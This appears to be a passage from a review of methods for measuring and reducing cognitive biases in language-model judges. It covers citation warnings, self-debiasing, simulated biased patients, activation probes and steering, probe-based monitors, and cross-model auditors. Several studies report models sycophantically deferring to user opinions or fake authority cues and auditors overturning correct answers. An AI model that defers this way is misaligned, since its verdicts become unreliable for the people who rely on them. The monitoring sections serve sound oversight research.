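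A better test would use four versions of each question: one with no citations, one with a citation on only the wrong answer, one with a citation on only the right answer, and one with citations on both. An overcorrecting judge would do better when only the wrong answer has a citation and worse when only the right answer does. The test should also include real citations that support their claims.

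Whether a warning is worth using then depends on how often cited answers are right. If *p* is the share of cited answers that are right, then

net benefit = (1 − p) × gain when the cited answer is wrong − p × loss when it is right

The warning raised Opus's score by 11.8 points on questions where the cited answer was wrong. When 70% of cited answers are right, the warning helps overall only if it lowers the score on those questions by less than 0.3 × 11.8 / 0.7, or 5.1 points. When 90% are right, the limit is 1.3 points. Yin and colleagues did not measure this loss, so their results can't show whether the warning would improve a judge that reads mostly accurate sources.

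### What stricter warnings cost

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, come closer to such a test. They first confirmed that newer judges favor citations. They took pairs of answers with identical content, added source titles and quoted evidence to one answer in each pair, and asked the judges to pick the better answer or call a tie, which was always the right verdict. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels alone had a strong effect, and added length did not explain the preference.

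They then tried increasingly strict warnings. When one answer was clearly right and the other wrong, the judges were at least 93.0% correct if the wrong answer had the citations, and they stayed mostly accurate if the right answer had them. This is some of the best evidence that a warning need not make a judge reject sound answers. However, the errors were obvious, such as a "no" after evidence that plainly supports "yes". A judge that can see the right answer doesn't need the citations, so the test provides little evidence about questions on which the judge is unsure.

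The drawback appeared when the differences between answers were subtler. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the answer with citations left out a step. For example, when asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, both answers said Coahuila, Mexico, but only the one without citations explained how the people living there were connected to the Black Seminoles. Two human annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs.

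When the prompt contained no warning, Claude chose the more complete answer every time. One of the stricter prompts told it to ignore citations but to use completeness to decide between equally correct answers. Claude then chose the more complete answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and called the rest ties, while DeepSeek chose it in 79.0%. Under the strictest prompt, the rate fell to 11.0% for Claude and 2.0% for GPT-5.5, but the judges were following an instruction to declare a tie whenever the final answers matched. Claude's 71.5% is more worrying because it often failed to make a distinction that the prompt explicitly required.

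The loss also depended on the model and the material. In 50 pairs of financial calculations, the same prompt left Claude at 94% and cut DeepSeek to 46%, so a developer can't assume that a warning that is harmless with one judge will be harmless with another.

Zhao and colleagues largely avoided the problem by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first reduces each answer to a plain record of its conclusions, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, then compares the two records. The records leave out source names and formatting. With this method, the commercial judges chose the more complete answer in at least 97.0% of cases. The first step involves some judging, since the model has to note missing support. The method also costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single verdict, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. It suits judgments about an answer's content better than judgments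 about whether to trust a source, because it removes source names.

### Earlier methods that rewrite the prompt

Earlier work tried to remove the cue before the model answers. In self-help, a method from Echterhoff and colleagues' BiasBuster framework, the model rewrites the prompt to make it less biased and then answers the new version. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea into self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD). The model splits the prompt into sentences, decides which ones might cause bias, names the bias and rewrites those sentences. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to fix.

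SACD is most useful when a prompt contains several cues. In one test, GPT-4o answered 100 yes-or-no questions about medical research, each with three cues pointing to the wrong answer. It got none right, with or without a warning. Self-help raised its accuracy to 77% and SACD to 88%. With a single cue, the two methods were nearly equal on GPT-4o. Weaker models benefited more from SACD's extra steps. On financial questions with several cues, GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% with self-help and 84.8% with SACD.

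These cues were easy to remove because each was a separate statement, such as "Most people think the correct answer is Option B". An invented study mixed into the text of a news article would be much harder to remove. As in the authority test, the cues always pointed to the wrong answer, although some would be worth keeping if they were true. One cue gave the share of questions with each answer, which is useful evidence when the figures are accurate. Another was a warning that one kind of mistake would be severely punished. Some mistakes do matter more than others; a doctor screening for cancer, for example, has good reason to treat a missed tumor as worse than a false alarm.

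### Patients who arrive with a wrong diagnosis

Most of these experiments ask a model to choose between short answers when the cue is obvious. In conversation, a cue can be present in everything the user says. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 cases from US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and six models from OpenAI and Google each played the doctor, choosing one of four answers after three rounds of conversation.

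In the ordinary version, the patient described the case accurately. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible but wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it, while still mentioning the facts against it. Zuo and colleagues tried several prompts on the biased version. One warned the doctor model to look for bias and to separate the patient's opinions from clinical facts. Another told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects, without mentioning bias. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

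| Doctor model | Accurate patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, with bias warning | Biased patient, told to consider all aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 63.3% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 39.8% |

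The biased patient lowered the doctor models' accuracy by 7 to 39 points and left GPT-3.5 no better than guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the models' wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected by chance.

The bias warning helped four models and made two worse. Debiasing prompts can also backfire on judgments of probability. The general reminder helped all six models and beat the warning on five of them. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the warning did poorly because the patient's slant was mixed in with real symptoms, so the model couldn't easily tell what to discount. A fake citation is easier to isolate, which may be why warnings worked much better in the authority test. For every doctor model except GPT-4o, having a separate reasoning model make the diagnosis from the finished conversation recovered more accuracy than either prompt.

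All six doctor models date from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones lost much less accuracy, so the drop may be smaller in current models. The simulated patients were unusually stubborn, and none of them had a correct hunch. The published comparison of prompts covers only the biased consultations, so the test would not have penalized a warning that made a model dismiss a patient who correctly recognized a returning illness.

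## Finding and suppressing bias in a model's internal activations

Warning prompts, self-critique and bias detectors work on a model's input or output text. Anyone running the model on their own computers can also examine and change the numbers it computes in between. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this to look for cognitive biases inside two models and suppress them. The bias scores fell, but it is doubtful that the method had found the biases.

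### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's list to predict the next word, so that list matters most for the answer. Researchers can treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

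A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a prompt from the model's activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labeled examples. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) argues that if such a simple classifier succeeds, information about the property must be easily accessible at that layer. The model may still not use that information in its answer.

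Steering changes the activations while the model is running. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts, one meant to encourage a bias and one meant to discourage it, and subtracted the average activations of the second kind from those of the first:

v = mean(h, encouraging prompts) − mean(h, discouraging prompts)

They scaled v to a length of 1 and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations h at every token:

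h' = h − αv

α sets the steering strength. Suppose a model has only two activations per token. Two encouraging prompts give (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two discouraging prompts give (2, 0) and (4, −2), which average (3, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

A probe with those two numbers as its weights gives readings of 4.6 and 7.4 for the encouraging prompts and 1.2 and 0.8 for the discouraging ones, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them. Steering the point (6, 3) with α = 2 moves it to (4.8, 1.4) and lowers its reading from 6 to 4. Steering the same point with α = 5 moves it to (3, −1), the average of the discouraging prompts. A step from (6, 3) at right angles to v, along (0.8, −0.6), would leave the reading at 6. If v represents the bias, subtracting it should reduce the bias much more than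 a step of the same length in another direction.

### Debiasing prompts that help one family and harm another

Huang and colleagues first measured bias in the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They sorted biases into four families and took the tests for each from an existing collection, including the one by Malberg and colleagues. They then added an instruction against the bias to the prompt. The last column gives the average change across the three models in percentage points, with positive numbers indicating improvement.

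| Family | Test | Result without the instruction | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Estimates and decisions with and without a cue | Answers shifted by 2.7 to 7.7 points | −4.4 |
| Information processing | Choosing between two answers shown in both orders | 30% to 66% of choices depended on the order | −1.1 |
| Social | Questions about people that the text does not settle | 83% to 91% correctly left open | +5.9 |
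| Response | Opinion questions with a list of options | First option chosen 77% to 79% of the time | +40.5 |

The average for judgment combines very different results. With the instruction, accuracy on framing rose from 17.7% to 24.3%, but accuracy on hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing rewards that come soon) fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with shortcuts that were valid in financial questions. The scoring may also have contributed to the drop. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the answer to the version without the cue, so an instruction that changed the model's answers in general could lower the score even if the new answers were sensible.

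The large improvement for opinion questions is hard to interpret because the prompts with the instruction also listed the options in a different order. One question asks whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. The ordinary prompt listed "get better" first, and the prompt with the instruction listed it last. A model that always answered "get better" would seem to have lost its preference for the first option, even if the instruction had no effect.

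The score is also slightly off, because it is highest when a model picks the first option half the time. Many of the questions have more than two options, so random choice would pick the first only 36.8% of the time, and a perfectly unbiased model would score about 74%.

### What the probes detected

Huang and colleagues next trained linear probes on the last token's activations at each of the 80 layers in both Llama and Qwen, using 214 to 3,000 pairs of prompts per family. In the first version, the control prompts began with a debiasing instruction and the biased prompts did not. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing. At the best layer, accuracy was 100% for all 30 biases in the judgment family. They concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction and not the bias.

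Huang and colleagues then rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained a short paragraph of guidance. In the judgment family, the guidance in one kind was that earlier examples are often reliable indicators of what will happen, and in the other that they do not reliably predict it. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, with 99.8% for judgment, 98.2% for information processing, 93.9% for social biases and 99.2% for response biases. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models represent biases as directions in their activations.

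In the revised prompts, Huang and colleagues made the two paragraphs of guidance on answer order the same length, so a probe can't use length to tell them apart. The paragraphs still differ in wording and recommend different things, so a probe could separate them by recognizing a phrase such as "do not reliably predict". At best, the probes show that a model's activations reflect whether it was told to trust a shortcut, which doesn't establish that it used the shortcut.

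In the information-processing prompts, for example, both paragraphs are about vivid events that are easy to recall, although the tests in that family are about the order of two answers. The paragraph meant to encourage the bias says such events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are", so it is also a warning. The probes still told the two paragraphs apart 98.2% of the time, so doing so can't have required a difference between biased and unbiased thinking.

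The new probes also fail a check that Huang and colleagues had applied to the old ones, which treats near-perfect accuracy in early layers as a sign of a superficial clue. The judgment probes averaged 99.82% accuracy over 80 layers. That leaves a total shortfall of 14.4 points, so no layer could be less than 85.6% accurate. For social biases, Llama's best layer was layer 2.

Another of their checks is less informative. A probe trained on one model scored 49.7% on the other, no better than guessing, and they had counted this against the first version. But failure to transfer doesn't show that a probe is superficial, because each model arranges its activations in its own way and the same concept could correspond to different numbers in each.

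Probes often pick up something other than their label. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the most informative feature for a sentiment probe responded almost identically to positive and negative examples, apparently because it detected the kind of text rather than its sentiment. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) similarly reports that most methods that look for a direction without labels find the most prominent feature instead of the one the researcher wants.

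A better test would be to train a probe on one wording of the guidance and try it on a completely different one. Better still, the labels could come from the model's behavior, as in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), which trained probes on whether the model had behaved sycophantically.

### What steering costs

A direction found with poor labels might still be useful if subtracting it reduced bias. Huang and colleagues subtracted directions at 31 strengths between 0 and 3, at three layers of each model, using 100 questions per bias family. At the best settings, bias scores fell by 26% to 32%. The best strengths were 2.6 to 3.0 for judgment and information-processing biases, but only 0.3 or 0.4 for Qwen's social and response biases.

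To find out what else steering changed, they ran the steered models on 25 benchmarks of medicine, reasoning, general knowledge and other skills. These runs used different, mostly much weaker settings, chosen by a rule that let a model lose up to half its accuracy on simple questions. In the table, the bias columns give the fall in the share of biased answers and the skill columns give the average change in benchmark scores, both in percentage points.

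| Family | Llama: strength | Fall in bias | Change in skill | Qwen: strength | Fall in bias | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

Llama kept its skills when tested at a strength that reduced bias by only 5 to 9 points. The larger reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, which the benchmark results don't cover. In an early trial, accuracy on ten basic questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. If Llama loses accuracy like this at the higher strengths, it may give fewer biased answers but would be useless as a judge.

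Qwen's scores fell severely where the steering was strong, dropping by 50.5 points on a test of medical questions with the judgment direction. Some of the averages may understate the damage because scores on a few benchmarks started near zero and could barely fall. Llama, for example, scored 0.5% on Winogrande before any steering. Random guessing on the benchmark's two-option questions should give about 50%, so the scoring was probably faulty.

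Huang and colleagues recommend prompts for social and response biases, and carefully monitored steering for judgment and information-processing biases. The second recommendation is weak because steering degraded Qwen the most on those two families of bias.

### Random directions work almost as well

Huang and colleagues also compared each learned direction with 100 random ones of the same length, at a strength of 1.5. Averaged over the two models and four families, the learned directions lowered the share of biased answers by 12.0 points and the random ones by 11.3. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the eight pairs of model and family, and the random directions did better in three. Huang and colleagues put the overall advantage of the learned directions at 1.6% and call it systematic, but "systematic" is hard to reconcile with those three cases.

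With 50 questions per family, the comparison could have missed a small advantage of the learned directions over random ones. But if the learned directions represented the bias, they should have won by a clear margin. Directions at right angles to the learned ones also worked about as well, as did directions learned from another family. For example, a direction learned from prompts about stereotypes reduced anchoring nearly as well as one learned from anchoring prompts. The most likely explanation, which Huang and colleagues also consider, is that almost any large enough disturbance to the activations lowers these scores.

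If steering simply disrupts the models, that could also explain why bias fell at similar rates in Llama and Qwen as the steering got stronger, even though the two models' directions were almost unrelated. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that the models share a functional organization.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing claims about steering, adds two stronger ones. One draws random directions only from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other uses the same pairs of prompts as the learned direction but randomly reverses some of the differences before averaging, which makes the labels meaningless. The learned directions in *CogBias* did not clearly beat even unrestricted random directions.

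### A direction fitted to changed verdicts

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found much better evidence that biases have an identifiable direction in judge models. They had judges score answers from 1 to 10, then score the same answers with an irrelevant cue added. One such cue was a note stating that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer as high-quality. Notes of this kind lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 5.84 to 4.28. Human raters found no meaningful difference in quality between answers with and without such notes.

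Xu and colleagues found the directions using only cases in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points, so their labels depended on what the judge did as well as what the prompt contained. They then added each direction to the activations for answers without a cue. The table compares the resulting shifts in Llama's scores, in points, with the shifts from adding other directions at the same strength.

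| Cue | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Poor ratings from reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Note that nobody had revised the answer | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Each direction moved the scores 6 to 11 times as far as random directions did, so simple disruption can't explain the effect. A direction fitted to a different cue still had about 40% of the effect, so the directions overlap, but each is also partly specific to its own cue.

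Xu and colleagues subtracted a direction from the model's activations and tested the effect on cases they had not used to find that direction. This removed 54% of the shift for missing citations, 51% for poor ratings and 45% for the note about revision. Having a language model rewrite the answer without the cue removed only 9% to 15%.

The judge was known to be biased in all these cases, so the experiment doesn't show how the same subtraction would affect a low score that an answer deserved. The subtraction also changed the ranking of the answers somewhat. When Xu and colleagues required the steered scores to stay closer to the original ranking, the reduction fell to between 38% and 45%. They present steering as a way to test what causes the bias, not as a finished fix.

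*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested whether steering overcorrects judges that favor text they wrote themselves. Three of its four steering directions reversed 97% of the biased verdicts. But the steering was unstable on verdicts that were already right, and it often overturned the judge's choice of its own text when that text was better.

The basic difficulty with steering is that it subtracts the same vector from the model's activations on every prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts that produce a steering direction. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied greatly from case to case and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the differences in activations between paired prompts pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs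 by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), which matches neither pair's difference.

The "judgment" family is therefore an unpromising target because it is so broad, covering everything from anchoring to sunk costs. Even sycophancy may be too broad. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that separate directions for deferring on facts and deferring on opinions steered models more effectively than one combined direction.

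### Monitoring a model while it answers

Huang and colleagues suggest that probes could detect a state likely to lead to bias before it affects the answer. This would take little compute, since a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token. They tried it by taking probe readings while Llama and Qwen wrote answers of up to 256 tokens, with 50 prompts per family.

A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen case of one kind than to a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama's probes scored 1.00 for social biases, 0.98 for information processing and 0.85 for judgment, but only 0.52 for response biases. A monitor would therefore have been useless for detecting Llama's bias toward the first option, one of its strongest. Qwen's probes scored between 0.78 and 0.97.

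Even the high scores again measure only how well the probes distinguish between the two kinds of guidance. A developer already knows which guidance is in the prompt, so a useful monitor has to predict which answers will be biased.

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction. Their main detector had an AUC of 0.97 for detecting whether an answer contained a negative cue. Predicting whether the cue would lower the judge's score was harder. A simple linear probe had an AUC of 0.85 overall and 0.82 on three sets of questions from sources absent from its training data. A more complex detector outperformed the linear probe on sources seen in training (0.90 versus 0.87), but its AUC fell to 0.75 on the unseen ones.

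For comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.63 when it read the answers and guessed which would get a lower score. This favors the probe because it had learned from the judge's past scores, while GPT-4o-mini had no examples. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same scores would show how much the activations add.

To build such a monitor, a developer would first need to run paired tests on the model to collect examples of verdicts that a cue did and did not change. The alarm threshold would have to account for how common biased verdicts are in ordinary use, because when they are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. The developer would also have to decide how to respond to an alarm, for example by asking the model again without the suspected cue, and retest the probe whenever the model changed.

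A bias probe from another model is a poor substitute for one from the model being audited. Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of three models, then compared the models' directions for the same bias. The similarity between models was 0.47 to 0.62, on a scale where unrelated directions score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Repeated estimates within one model scored above 0.91.

Outsiders can't use these methods on closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send and receive text, but not read or change the activations. For this reason, GPT-4o-mini appears only in the first stage of *CogBias*. An outside auditor could study an open model instead, but would learn little about the closed one. The alignment that Xu and colleagues used wouldn't solve this, because it requires activations from both models. The company could run a probe itself and share the readings,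 which an auditor could then check against the results of paired tests.

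## A second model that audits the first model's reasoning

An auditor model reads another model's reasoning and gives the final verdict. Unlike probes and steering, it needs only text, so it works with closed commercial models too.

The idea comes partly from psychology. People notice cognitive biases more readily in others than in themselves, and language models may have a similar weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often left errors in their own output uncorrected but fixed the same errors when they came from another source. However, Yin and colleagues found no such difference when Claude Opus 4.6 checked verdicts for bias.

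### How the chain works

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested auditors from different companies. The first model reads a question containing a cue and writes out its reasoning and answer. The auditor then receives the same question, including the cue, with the first model's reasoning and answer, and makes the final decision. Its instructions describe it as a lead evaluator reviewing an analyst's work and don't mention bias. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance which questions contain a cue, and a warning could distort the auditor's decision.

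The written reasoning can show where a judgment went wrong. In one history question, the correct answer was that a farmers' movement had won laws regulating railroads, but the prompt quoted a Harvard professor who favored a different answer, the abolition of child labor. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly that child labor reform came later. Its reasoning then raised the possibility that it was missing something, and it chose the direct election of senators, which neither the evidence nor the professor supported. An auditor reading this could see that the model had abandoned a sound argument.

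The experiment used nine models from six families and 50 questions each in math, chemistry, history and psychology, for a total of 200 questions per cue. The bandwagon cue was a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a particular option, and the authority cue attributed an option to leading professors. The distraction cue was an irrelevant paragraph, and the sycophancy cue was a remark such as "I personally think the answer is option B." In the main test, Qwen2.5-72B always answered first, and five models from other companies each served as auditor in turn.

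### A resistant model can be a poor auditor

The table gives each model's accuracy when it answered alone with the cue present and when it audited Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Bandwagon, alone | As auditor | Authority, alone | As auditor | Distraction, alone | As auditor | Sycophancy, alone | As auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0% | – | 66.5% | – | 95.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
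| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 82.8% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 71.5% | 89.5% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 88.0% | 71.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted the bandwagon cue best when it answered alone, but it was the worst auditor for that cue. The best auditor depended on the bias. GPT-4o led on three cues, but on the sycophancy cue its audit left accuracy slightly below Qwen's without an audit, while GLM-5's audit raised accuracy by 23.5 points. Auditing lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of auditor and cue.

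Wang and colleagues explain that a good auditor must overturn the first model's particular mistakes, which is a different skill from avoiding such mistakes itself. This is plausible but can't fully explain Kimi's result. Qwen alone answered 166 of the 200 bandwagon questions correctly, but only 80 answers were correct after Kimi's audit. If the first answers were about as accurate in both runs, Kimi must have replaced at least 86 correct answers with wrong ones.

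Kimi did about as badly when it audited a different model. In a chain of six models, where each audited the one before it, accuracy with the bandwagon cue was 39.0% when Kimi came last, after MiniMax. The same six models scored 61.5% with GLM-5 last and 83.5% with Qwen last. Each of these three models scored about the same in shorter chains or alone, so the result seems to depend mostly on how the last model handles auditing.

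The prompt may be part of the cause. The published version asks for a final choice of "A or B", although the questions have up to ten options. An auditor that followed this literally would discard many correct answers. The prompt can't be the only cause, since Kimi still scored 80.5% with the distraction cue. A rerun with a corrected prompt would show how much it matters.

Auditors can also fail by relying too much on the first model's answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had 12 open-weight models review one another's answers to questions that contained no bias cues. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 on its own. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answer of 10, it worked out the right range but copied Llama's incomplete list of primes and also answered 10. When the first model was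 wrong and a stronger reviewer had answered correctly on its own, the final answer was right only 40% of the time.

Reading the first model's reasoning may encourage this. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges and that well-written but misleading reasoning can still fool strong ones. Wang and colleagues credit their method's success to the auditor's access to the reasoning, but their two-model results don't include an auditor that sees only the answer.

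### When an audit improves accuracy

An audit helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let *a* be the first model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the auditor corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the auditor makes wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × h

An auditor raises accuracy only if c/h, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers divided by the rate at which it spoils right ones, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the first model's accuracy. With the sycophancy cue, Qwen's accuracy is 65.5%, so the ratio has to exceed 1.9. With the distraction cue, Qwen's accuracy is 95.5%, so the ratio has to exceed 21, and all five auditors lowered accuracy with that cue.

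*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), which proposes this check, gives an example of a model that starts with 91.8% of its answers right. After an expert disagrees with it, the model corrects 70.0% of its errors but also changes 27.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy falls by 19.7 percentage points.

Even a successful audit may add little beyond the auditor's own answer. GLM-5 scored 89.0% on sycophancy when auditing Qwen and 88.5% alone, so a developer could have asked GLM-5 directly. Only six of the 20 combinations beat both models alone, by at most 5.7 points. Zhang and Shrestha similarly found that review beat the stronger model alone in only nine of 96 combinations.

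### Choosing an auditor for each bias

Since no auditor was best for every cue, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that picks one according to the type of bias:

score = 0.2 × d + 0.3 × r + 0.5 × e

Here *d* measures how differently the auditor and the first model respond to prompts, *r* is the auditor's accuracy when working alone with that cue, and *e* is its accuracy as an auditor in a trial run. For the authority cue, GPT-4o has *d* = 0.065, *r* = 0.780 and *e* = 0.825, which gives 0.660. Kimi has *d* = 0.121, *r* = 0.820 and *e* = 0.520, which gives 0.530. The rule therefore picks GPT-4o. Without the trial results, it would pick Kimi for every cue, and average accuracy would fall to 66.0%.

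The trial mostly determines which auditor the rule selects. The difference in *d* between Kimi and GPT-4o changes the score by only 0.011, and using *e* alone selects the same auditor for the authority cue. In practice, the rule amounts to trying several auditors on a given judge and keeping the best.

The trial used half of the questions, and the final test used the other half. The rule selected GLM-5 for sycophancy and GPT-4o for everything else.

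| Method | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no audit | 90.0% | 73.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o always audits | 89.5% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Auditor chosen by bias | 89.5% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% |

The rule's entire advantage over GPT-4o comes from sycophancy. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions, which is about as accurate as the rule and takes one model call instead of two.

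The rule also works only if the bias is identified correctly, which Wang and colleagues assume. Their detector looks for keywords such as "majority", "survey", "expert" or any two-digit percentage. It catches every cue in their test because they chose the keywords to match their own cues. But a news article about inflation could trigger it without containing a misleading cue, and it could miss a reworded cue. Such mistakes could greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy on bandwagon questions is 57.5% when they are sent to GLM-5, compared with 83.0% with no audit.

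The best auditor also differs between tasks. When the models had to choose the better of two responses after the user had stated a preference, GPT-4o was a better auditor than GLM-5. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, but guessing would get about 50%. The audit mostly stopped Qwen from following the user's preference, but it didn't make Qwen a good judge.

### Which differences are larger than the sampling error

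Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but these can be estimated from the number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 83% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.7 points and the 95% margin is about ±5 points. The margin for a difference between two results is larger. The last three rows of the table use the 100 test questions per cue.

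| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi alone against Kimi as auditor, bandwagon | 47.5 points | ±8.2 |
| GLM-5 audit against no audit, sycophancy | 23.5 points | ±7.9 |
| GPT-4o audit against no audit, authority | 16.3 points | ±8.4 |
| GPT-4o audit against no audit, bandwagon | 5.7 points | ±6.8 |
| GPT-4o audit against no audit, sycophancy | −1.5 points | ±9.4 |
| Auditor chosen by bias against GPT-4o always | 6.0 points | ±2.9 |
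| Auditor chosen by bias against no audit | 7.9 points | ±4.8 |
| GPT-4o always against no audit | 1.9 points | ±5.1 |

The two main findings, Kimi's fall and GLM-5's advantage over GPT-4o on sycophancy, are both far too large to be chance. But there is no good evidence that GPT-4o's audit made sycophancy worse, or that always using GPT-4o was better than skipping the audit. The margins of error treat all the answers as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so comparing results question by question would probably narrow them.

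The bandwagon results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Qwen's unaudited accuracy was 83.0% on all 200 questions but 90.0% on the half used for the final test. GPT-4o's apparent gain of 5.7 points became a loss of half a point.

### Whether models from different companies share blind spots

The case for an outside auditor assumes that models from different companies make different mistakes. The measure *d* is supposed to capture this. It comes from *LLM DNA*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They send the same prompts to each model, convert the replies into numbers that represent their meaning, and compress these into a short list for each model. Models with similar lists tend to behave similarly. They used 600 prompts, but Wang and colleagues used only five.

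The distances don't support the assumption. Qwen and GPT models were only 0.045 to 0.065 apart, about as close as models from the same family, yet GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the four cues. Kimi was the most distant from the other models and one of the worst auditors. Five prompts are too few to be conclusive, and models that phrase their replies differently may still make the same mistakes.

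Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test their conclusion that the auditor has to be a different model. Their same-family chain has Qwen2.5-72B auditing the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, whereas their other chains have an outside model auditing Qwen2.5-72B. A fair test would also have Qwen2.5-72B audit itself. It would need a control in which the model answers again without an audit, because reconsidering alone can change many answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider questions on which they had disagreed, even though they couldn't see one another's answers.

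Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

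Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The errors of nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Two such judges would provide about 1.4. Pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

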